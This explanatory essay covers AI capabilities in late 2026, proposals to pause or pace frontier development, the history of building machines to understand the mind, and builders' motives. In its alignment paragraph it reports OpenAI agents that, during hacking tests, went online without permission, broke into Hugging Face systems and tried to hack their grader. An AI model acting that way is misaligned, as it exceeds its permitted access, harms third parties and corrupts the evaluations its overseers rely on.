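# Why people build artificial intelligence, and whether to pause and decide what it is for

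## What is being built, and what a pause would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that makes computers do work that people do by thinking, such as translating a contract, reading an X-ray or writing a program. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and a few other companies compete to build the most capable general systems. Their builders give many reasons, from curing disease to national security. Since at least 2023, other people have asked whether the builders should stop or slow down until everyone knows more about what these systems are and what they are for. In September 2026, the four biggest laboratories themselves endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

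Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, which companies build in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model until it predicts well what comes next, which gives the model its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the longest and most expensive stage. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Finally, the developer may give the model tools, such as a web browser, and let it work through a long task unattended. People call a model used this way an agent. A proposal to "pause AI" might mean stopping any of these stages, or only the release of the finished product.

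### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Both are frontier models but won't be for long, so a rule that covers "the frontier" will apply to different systems over time.

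Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A single system that could do the jobs of a firm's accountant, translator and engineers as well as they did would be AGI, but even the best chess program is not, because it can only play chess. Definitions differ, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans on most tasks, which is a higher standard than matching them.

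Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work. Such a system might design a drug that works in every trial, even though the world's best chemists cannot understand why, and it might be just as far ahead of human experts in law, engineering and military planning.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The best-known recent failure, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, happened while the company was testing its agents' hacking ability. The agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, which had nothing to do with the task, and that they also tried to hack the "grader" that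 scored their work. Business Standard reports that these models ran with fewer safeguards than the ones OpenAI sells because the test was meant to measure maximum hacking ability.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research faster. An agent does part of that work when it writes the code for a training run, launches the run and monitors it. Writers use the term in a wide and a narrow sense, which causes a lot of confusion. OpenAI uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs its own successor with no human help. When Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen", and OpenAI maintained that the fully autonomous kind was not happening, they did not necessarily disagree.

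### How capable the systems are in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express). It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It also said the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

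Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgment. Still, the judgment of an outside group with that much access is better evidence than a company's own account.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents succeed at actual research work. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These averages cover widely varying results, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

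Mathematics may have moved further still. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *AI #196*) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in the subject. He says they wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Models do best where a machine can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, and choosing a research direction gives none for months, if ever. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

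The writer Naam makes the same point against the forecasters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. His objection also applies to METR's figure of 1.9, which relies on a benchmark index, and METR concedes that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain. But OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success on real tasks in seven months, so the objection seems to cast more doubt on the size of the speed-up than on its existence. People still run the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development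 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

### Three senses of "motive"

There are three kinds of answer to the question of why people build artificial intelligence, and people often give one as if it were another. The first is a person's reason, which is what she hopes to achieve. The second is the incentive that keeps the work funded, which may have little to do with her hopes. The third is the argument that would justify the work, and whether it is sound doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it or acts on it.

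Amodei is a useful case because he has written about all three. His reason for building AI is to cure disease. He started out as a biologist, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls joining the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. The incentive is financial. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, the largest flotation in history according to UA.News, and its new shareholders presumably expect a return whether or not AI helps cure diseases.

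His justification is that other people will build powerful AI anyway, some of them in authoritarian states, so it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders and to pull the others towards its standards. He calls this a "race to the top".

The argument about rivals requires a company at the frontier of general AI, whereas someone who cared only about curing cancer might be content with AI that did only biology. The argument also depends on the factual claim that a careful leader makes the field safer on balance, and Amodei grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) replies that Anthropic's example also draws others into racing for superintelligence, which does more harm than good if even Anthropic's standards fall far short. If he is right, the justification fails, but that doesn't make Amodei any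 less sincere, and the funding would continue for at least a while. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Keeping that promise would mean stopping despite a financial incentive to continue.

People who want to slow down have mixed motives as well. Each new frontier model costs more than the last, and Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks a slower pace would help investors see how the laboratories will turn a profit, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, an article in the Chinese edition of UA.News. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has the opposite interest, but neither interest determines whether slowing down is wise.

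### Pauses, pacing and bans

"Pause" can mean different things. In an essay on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). UA.News called this a six-week pause, but in the same essay Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It is better to compare proposals by what stops, for whom, and what would start it again than by whether they are called pauses.

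| | What stops | For whom | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training of more capable frontier models | Those who sign up, or those whom a law covers | A date |
| Conditional pause | The same | The same | Proof that a stated condition holds |
| Pacing | Particular training runs, uses or releases, while development as a whole goes on | Frontier developers | Safeguards catching up, case by case |
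| Ban | A class of system, such as superintelligence; other AI carries on | Everyone within reach of the law | Nothing, unless lawmakers repeal it |

The 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop for at least six months belongs in the first row, pauses with a time limit. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, belongs in the second, pauses with a condition, because in an interview in late 2026 he called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place (thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but it may arrive before the safety work is done. A condition ties the pause to its purpose, but somebody has to judge when things are "much better", and a company losing money every week will want to declare the condition met early.

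Pacing is closest to the caution flag in motor racing, when the cars keep moving behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Siegler (2026) draws this comparison in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training. Under one of his proposals, a company that finishes a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next ones, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). The company could keep training and selling models in the meantime, because the delay would apply only to using AI to speed up AI development.

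Conditional pauses and pacing both make progress depend on safeguards, but they differ in what happens by default. A conditional pause stops the training of stronger models now, and developers must meet its conditions before they can resume. Pacing lets training continue until a developer reaches some threshold without adequate safeguards. Two people could agree on every safety test and still disagree about which default to choose, depending on how close they think the danger is.

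Real cases can fit more than one row. Anthropic's delay is due to end in January, but it is also conditional, because Amodei says he will extend it if progress on safety disappoints him. It applies only to Anthropic, and it covers pre-training of the next flagship model while smaller research continues. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes something between pacing and a ban. It asks for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rule out some systems, but the company expects to raise the limits as confidence in safety grows.

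People may skip the "For whom" column more often than any other. When Amodei calls a pause undesirable because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause by America or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties, since someone could consistently support that while opposing a unilateral pause.

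### Time for safety work and time to decide

Amodei writes that the question about slowing down was always how to use the extra time. He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic is using its delay for this kind of work. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others.

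He also says, almost in passing, that society needs the time for public deliberation about how to use the technology. This is a different project from alignment, which is about getting a system to pursue the aims someone intends and leaves open which aims those should be. If researchers solved alignment completely next month, a pause for safety work could end. But a pause to decide what people want from AI would have barely started, because people would still not have agreed on which aims to give it.

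The bacteria objection doesn't apply here either. Engineers need capable models to experiment on, but citizens can debate whether they want superintelligence at all before anyone builds it. They might debate it better after seeing what current systems do.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that monitoring and alignment will hold progress back in the near term, but that "soon" society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). For the near term, OpenAI proposes a test of whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It proposes no test for the later decision and names no body that would make it on society's behalf.

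## Building machines to understand the human mind

Before there was an AI industry, several founders of the field wanted to build thinking machines to find out how people think. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, said at the end of *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, that trying to make a thinking machine "will help us greatly in finding out how we think ...". Building a working model of the human mind to learn what people are can be called self-modelling.

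A machine built to help people understand the human mind has to work the way the mind does, not just perform well. A psychologist studying translators, for example, needs a machine that translates the way they do, and one that makes none of their mistakes is a worse model of them, even if a company selling translations would prefer it. AI could therefore get much better at its tasks while people learn less about themselves from it. Most of the argument below is about whether this has happened.

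### What the founders hoped for

Turing based his argument on what he called the universality of digital computers. With enough storage and the right program, a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate, so if the brain is such a machine, a computer can imitate it. He admitted that the brain might not be such a machine, since the physicist Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics made its behaviour impossible to calculate, and that nobody yet knew how to write the program. He thought copying the human body would be futile, with results as unpleasant as artificial flowers, but he saw thinking as different because it was still "rather mysterious to us".

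He was also uneasy that a machine that could think might think better than people do. He expected humans to feel humbled as a species even if they could still turn off the power "at strategic moments".

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing compared a programmer to someone who plants a seed. The plant comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination, and a machine may do something original even if its programmer cannot follow how. This weakens the case for building machines to understand the mind, because somebody could grow a thinking machine and learn nothing about thinking. Pre-training a large language model is much more like planting a seed than writing down a theory.

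*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It proposed a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. On this view, a program that simulates a feature of intelligence is also a complete description of it. But most of the proposed topics were about what machines might do, such as use language or improve themselves, and the proposal never gives understanding the human mind as its purpose. It comes closest in the short biography of Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, who simulated networks of nerve cells partly to test theories in neurophysiology.

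Allen Newell is a clear example of a researcher who built AI to understand the human mind. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a tribute from the year he died, he spent his career on a single question, the nature of the mind. He began using computer simulation as his main tool for studying it in the autumn of 1955, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997). He did much of the work with Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

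Some researchers still give the same reason. Futurism's *Why Should We Bother Building Human-Level AI?* collected quick answers from five of them at a conference, and two talked about understanding ourselves. The others mentioned reasons such as the intellectual challenge and more efficient lives. Five quick answers are weak evidence of what drives a field, but they do suggest that the idea lasted beyond its founders' time.

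### From a theory to a program and back

In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), Simon and Newell explained how building programs is supposed to help researchers understand the mind. A researcher starts with a guess about a mental process, for example that people solve puzzles by comparing what they have with what they want, then looking for a move that reduces the difference. She turns the guess into a program built from simple operations, like storing two symbols and comparing them, and runs it.

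Running the program tests whether the theory is complete. A psychologist can write that a person "has an insight" without explaining how, but "a computer program containing magical instructions does not run". Minsky and Seymour Papert applied the same test to eyesight in their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, writing that anyone with a serious theory of vision should be able to use it to make a "Seeing Machine".

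If the program solves the puzzle, the researcher collects a detailed record of people solving the same puzzle, looks for differences, and revises the program. She repeats this on other tasks with the same set of basic operations, so that she can't invent a new mechanism whenever the old ones fail. Much later, she looks for counterparts in the brain. The program may not use abilities that people are known to lack, such as very fast arithmetic.

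Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw first tried this with the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. The number of possibilities in a blind search for those proofs would have had hundreds or thousands of digits. The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to choose promising steps, and for the harder proofs it typically searched about 50 branches. This showed that simple operations and selective search are enough to do something that takes thought in a person. But predicting a result does not explain how it is produced, and Simon and Newell acknowledged that the program did not show that people prove theorems this way.

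### A student and a program on the same proof

In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon compared their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), with a student solving a logic problem. They gave the student twelve rules for rewriting logical expressions and asked him to think aloud. He started with (R ⊃ ¬P) · (¬R ⊃ Q), which means "if R then not P, and if not R then Q". He had to turn it into ¬(¬Q · P), which means "it is not the case that Q is false and P is true".

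GPS approached such problems with means-ends analysis. It compared the current expression with the target, picked a difference, and looked up a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the rule did not fit the expression, changing the expression so that it fit became a subgoal.

Rule 8 keeps one half of an "and" expression and drops the other. Rule 6 rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B". Rule 7 merges two halves of an expression that share a term.

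| The student, thinking aloud | The trace of GPS |
|---|---|
| Considers rule 8, then sees that he would lose either P or Q, and he needs both | Applies rule 8 to get the left half, finds Q missing and rejects it; gets the right half, finds P missing and rejects that |
| Wants to remove the "if … then" signs, so he uses rule 6 on both halves and hopes to use rule 7 next | Sets rule 7 as a goal, finds the wrong connectives, and uses rule 6 on each half in turn, reaching (¬R ∨ ¬P) · (R ∨ Q) |
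| Notices that one R lacks a "not", and decides he should have used rule 6 on the left half only | Finds the same mismatch and applies rule 6 to the right half again, which turns it back into "if not R then Q" |
| Sees that the remaining "if … then" blocks rule 7, and admits he is lost | Meets the same obstacle and abandons the subgoal |

The match is close except in the third row, which is the most instructive. There the student went back and corrected an earlier decision, while GPS reached the same expression only by making another forward move that happened to cancel the previous one. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to what the student did. The comparison showed that their theory had no way to represent a person's memory of his own steps as things he could take back, a gap that an essay about problem solving would probably never have revealed.

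The agreement is less impressive because it covers one student on one problem, and because Newell and Simon had designed GPS with transcripts like his in mind. Psychologists had mostly given up the method by the 1990s, partly because nobody found a systematic way to combine many people's transcripts. But the idea that people search selectively through possibilities when a problem is unfamiliar has survived.

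Simon and Newell also recognised that a good problem solver does whatever the problem demands, so its behaviour reveals much about the problem and little about the solver. Two quite different minds will both find the short proof if there is one. Their differences show when a task pushes them to their limits. Psychologists used such tasks to learn that people hold about seven symbols in short-term memory and need five or ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. The tasks people fail at are therefore the most useful for testing whether a machine works like a person.

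### Why a mind that models itself is puzzled

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Minsky defined one object as a model of another only for some observer, and only so far as that observer can use the first to answer his own questions about the second. A map of the underground is a good model of London for someone changing trains and a poor one for someone on foot. Whether something is a model of the mind therefore depends on what the observer wants to know.

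Minsky then applied the definition to people. A person carries a model of the world in his head, and that model includes a model of himself, which he uses to answer questions like how tall he is. To say what kind of thing he is, he also needs a description of his self-model. Minsky thought the self-model has two loosely separated parts, one about the body as a physical object and the other about goals, meanings and other people. Someone who examines such a model will report that he has a body and also a mind. He will get confused if he tries to say more, because the two parts overlap in complicated ways.

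Free will is explained in a similar way. When a man examines how his mind works, he recognises rules in some regions and not in others. He dislikes the thought that rules control him, and pure chance seems no better. So he adds a third region, the will. He can say nothing about it, because as soon as he notices a regularity there, he moves it to the region of rules.

Minsky offered no experiment and called part of this a conjecture. But if he is right, any system that describes itself with a simplified model should run into some of the old puzzles about mind and body, and building one would be a way to check. He expected intelligent machines to be as stubborn and confused about consciousness as people are, and he warned that we could learn from their convictions only about their models of themselves.

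Language models make this check harder because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing about consciousness, and so would repeat human puzzlement even if they had no self-model. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues avoided this problem by examining how systems work instead of what they report. They derived fourteen properties to look for in a machine from scientific theories of human consciousness, such as the theory that a mind is conscious of whatever it broadcasts to all its specialised parts at once. They judged that none of the systems they examined was a strong candidate for consciousness, though this judgement covers only systems of that time. The exercise made vague theories of self-modelling specific enough to check. It can't show which theory is true of people, because each theory only implies its own conclusion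 about the machine.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) presents Centaur, the most ambitious recent attempt at a general model of human behaviour. Centaur starts from human data, whereas Newell and Simon wrote their program first and turned to the data afterwards.

For the 2024 preprint *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote them as plain text in a dataset called Psych-101. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and has to weigh the one that has paid well so far against the one she knows less about. The team then added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained only those, which came to 0.15% of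 the total. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a human choice, so that it would learn to predict people's choices rather than the experiments' instructions.

The team first tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from training. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the untuned Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur typically assigned about 64% probability to the choice a person made, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

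The next tests went beyond the training data. Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships that search planets for treasure, and Centaur also predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets that it had never seen. After training on a task with two slot machines, it could also predict choices in a version with three. When the team let it play by itself, its runs had the same spread of strategies as a human population. In another study, it correctly predicted human players' choices 64% of the time, but only 35% for an artificial player with matched statistics. Human participants had done much the same. Centaur's internal states also predicted brain scans from 94 people better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained it on brain data.

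The hardest test was logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately kept out of Psych-101. On items based on the American law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92, where lower is better. Questions on that test normally have five possible answers, and a model that gave each an equal chance would score 1.61. If the experiment kept the usual format, Centaur had learned little about how people reason through such questions.

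Critics say that Centaur predicts without explaining. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of prediction as explanation, grants that the project made useful contributions, including a large dataset in a common format. It also credits the method with sparing psychologists the work of designing a model. But for Newell and Simon, psychologists stated their theories by designing models. A psychologist who leaves that work to a language model and a training procedure gets accurate predictions from something almost as opaque as the person whose behavior it predicts.

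It's also unclear what Centaur learned from its data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the possibility that hidden regularities in Psych-101 account for part of Centaur's apparent success. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University found signs of this in 2025, when they gave Centaur misleading instructions and it often still produced the answers typical of the original experiment. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could repeat back as many as 256 digits, while people can usually manage about seven. Newell and Simon would not allow that kind of ability in a program meant to explain human thought.

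Centaur's makers reply that a good predictor shows how much there is to explain. In a case study, people chose between two products on the basis of expert ratings. The researchers used a language model to generate a simple rule for how people decide. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule got wrong, since those errors could not be mere noise, and used them to improve the rule. The result was a short, readable strategy that predicted about as well as Centaur. Used this way, Centaur helps researchers find theories, and it doesn't have to resemble a mind to do so.

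Minsky's definition settles some of the disagreement. By that definition, Centaur is a good model for someone who wants to know what people will choose in a familiar kind of experiment, but not yet for someone who wants to know how they choose, although it may help that person find a good model.

### What likeness leaves out

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues object to the whole method. They use the term "makeism" for the belief that if people manage to build a mind, they will thereby understand it. One of their objections is that, although a machine that shared our mechanisms would behave as we do, it doesn't follow that a machine that behaves as we do shares our mechanisms. Two children may write down the same correct sum, for example, when one counted on her fingers and the other remembered the answer.

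They also offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed, and that real learning systems have built-in biases that may suit real human data. His objection looks serious, since a problem that is intractable in general can be manageable in the cases that actually come up. But the point about mechanisms doesn't depend on the proof.

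Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that the scientific reason for building human-level AI gets "the flow of information backwards", because nobody can copy a complicated system without first knowing how it works. People can light a fire without knowing chemistry, they write, but they can't build a human-level intelligence by accident and then take it apart to see how people work.

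The first half of that has held up poorly, because laboratories have since made great progress by training capable systems without any theory of human thought. Yet this makes the second half more convincing. If a machine can do difficult intellectual work without anyone understanding how people do it, its success is no evidence that anyone understands this. Dietrich and colleagues sum this up as "Emulation is not explanation".

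A believer in self-modelling can answer that machines are easier to examine than brains. Researchers can record every number inside a network, change one and run the same task again, and no ethics committee would let them do that to a person. Their findings are about the network, but they can suggest a mechanism nobody had thought of, which experimenters can then look for in people.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried more about what a program can't contain. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that much of what a person knows comes from having a body, from having been a child, and from living among other people who will die. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li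 and Smart, 2024) lists him among the critics who saw the field's neglect of embodiment as a major failing.

Newell and Simon could answer that comparing a program with people will reveal anything the program leaves out, but the comparison covers only what the experiment measures. Psych-101 contains the choices participants made in tasks that can be written as text, and a model could match all of them without having anything that corresponds to grief. Weizenbaum feared that people would come to treat the part of the mind they could program as the whole.

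In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that today's AI systems reflect what people have recorded about themselves rather than human nature itself. That record leaves things out, some groups wrote far more of it than others, and all of it comes from the past. Someone who uses these systems to learn what humans are may therefore mistake old habits for permanent limits, even though people can decide to become something else.

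Psych-101 is an example, because its participants came mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. But a mirror is still useful to anyone who knows how it distorts. A model trained on a society's writing can show patterns of prejudice that no single reader would notice, which is a form of self-knowledge, though only about one society at one time. Vallor's objection seems much stronger against grand claims about "the human mind" than against careful studies of this kind.

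Another complication is that people change their idea of themselves as the machines improve. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, watched children play with early computers and electronic toys for *The Second Self* (1984). Children used to judge whether something was alive by whether it could move by itself. When a toy talked and won games, they asked what it knew and whether it had feelings, and they decided that people were special because of their emotions. Adults, who had traditionally distinguished humans from animals by their ability to reason, similarly began to see feelings as what separated humans from computers.

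So AI has already changed how people see themselves, though nobody has completed a model of the mind. It is hard to say whether that counts as learning something. The children had learned, correctly, that a toy could win at noughts and crosses without feeling anything. But people who define themselves by what machines can't yet do will have to revise that definition whenever a new product does one of those things.

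### Whether self-understanding needs more powerful machines

If governments stopped companies from training more capable frontier models, efforts to understand the human mind by building machines would lose very little at first. Newell and Simon worked with computers far weaker than a modern phone. Training Centaur took about five days on a single graphics processor, starting from a model that Meta had already released for free. That model and the many others like it would still exist during a pause.

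Tiny models probably wouldn't be enough, though. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur reliably predicted people's behavior in six further kinds of experiment that were absent from its training data, while smaller models and models without the extra tuning did so less consistently. General knowledge from pre-training seems to help a lot. A larger base model might predict better still, but Centaur's critics already concede that it predicts well. They want explanation, and for that researchers need better experiments and more time studying the insides of existing models.

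Past a certain point, making an AI more capable makes it a worse model of a person. Centaur's memory for digits was too good to resemble a human's. A superintelligence would be too good at nearly everything, so it would be a very poor model of people. It might still excel at neuroscience and discover how the brain works, but then it would be a research tool, and the argument for building it would be the same as the argument for building it to cure disease.

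Autonomy is the better argument for going further. People have goals of their own, but Dietrich and colleagues note that even in advanced learning systems, the motivation comes from the user or trainer. A complete model of the mind would presumably have to want things and remember its past for years. That wouldn't require superhuman ability. Researchers in developmental robotics already build modest robots that learn somewhat as infants do, starting from what psychologists know about children. The moral objection would grow stronger as such work came closer to success, because a machine with a human-like psychology could probably suffer. Dietrich and colleagues expect that research ethics boards would intervene well before anyone finished building one.

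Frontier AI companies are mostly not trying to understand the human mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people "at most economically valuable work", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe another influential definition that is deliberately based on what a system achieves, regardless of whether it does so the way a person would. Researchers who mainly want to understand people could therefore accept a long halt in frontier development and continue most of their work, as long as the rules let them study existing models.

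## Curiosity, medicine, profit and national power

Most people who build frontier AI have motives other than developing a theory of the mind. Some want to find out whether it can be done, some hope to cure diseases, many want to make money, and governments want an advantage over their rivals. People with any of these motives can also argue that someone worse will build AI if they don't. This argument largely explains why so many companies are building a technology that their own leaders call dangerous.

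### Curiosity

The best-known statement of this motive comes from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after it works.

He said this while explaining how his advice on the hydrogen bomb might have been different. People usually take it as a remark about the atomic bomb, which he did say had gone the same way. In late 1949 he and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. By early 1951 physicists had a much more elegant design, and he testified that he couldn't imagine their report having the same tone if they had known about it. The new design made the bomb easier to build but no less terrible to use. The existence of a workable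 design also meant that the Soviet Union might find it, which is a better reason to reconsider. Still, by his own account the appeal of the problem had some influence on what he thought the country should do, as well as on what he wanted to work on.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, echoed Oppenheimer in 2015. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reports a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and author of a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton did not expect AI before 2070, and thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that really "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

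This is fairly good evidence, because the answer made Hinton look worse than the usual arguments, such as medicine, would have. He later changed his mind. When he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, *'The Godfather of AI' Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* reported that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but that he "does not say that anymore". By then he thought that machines smarter than people might be much closer than he had believed, and curiosity may be easier to indulge when any harm is fifty years away.

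Curiosity draws talented people to AI research, but they need someone to pay for their computers. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led research at OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that powerful ideas from top people mattered more than massive clusters of machines. If that had stayed true, a few curious researchers on modest salaries might have built AGI. But frontier training turned out to need the clusters too, so the researchers had to find people with motives other than curiosity to buy them.

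### The relief of suffering

Amodei gives the most personal medical reason for building AI. He lost his father, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

The order of events supports his account. He was a biologist first and moved to AI in 2014, when nobody could sell a chatbot. People who invent a noble motive usually do so after the work becomes profitable. His motive is also easy to share, because almost everyone has lost somebody to a disease that a later generation will be able to treat. A researcher who works on a general tool can hope to help with all such diseases at once.

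The medical argument is weakest in its step from medicine to general AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people can have the beneficial inventions without AGI by building what he calls "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable but doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a narrow model that helps biologists a great deal but can't do general work such as running a company.

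Amodei would argue that predicting protein shapes is one step among many. Someone still has to guess which protein matters in a disease, think of an experiment, notice that the result is odd and work out why, and those are general skills. So the disagreement is partly about biology. The wish to cure disease is a poor reason to build superintelligence if a dozen good narrow tools would remove most of the obstacles to medical research, but a much better one if research is held up by a shortage of good scientists. Nobody has settled this, and people who want to cure disease as fast as possible can disagree about it in good faith.

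### Profit

The commercial case for AGI is that firms spend far more on salaries than on software. A company that sells a replacement for an accountant, rather than accounting software, can compete for her salary. Aguirre puts the world economy's output at about $100 trillion a year and says companies hope to capture a significant fraction of it by automating human labour. Even 1% would be $1 trillion a year.

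OpenAI's early history shows how people who started with other aims came to need money. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and Sam Altman and Musk drafted an announcement describing it as free of any obligation to make financial returns. The plan was to raise $100 million, but Musk objected that this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Musk later wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Donors don't give that much, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

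Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, about 600 times the total OpenAI collected as a charity. In early 2025, Aguirre put annual investment across the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars.

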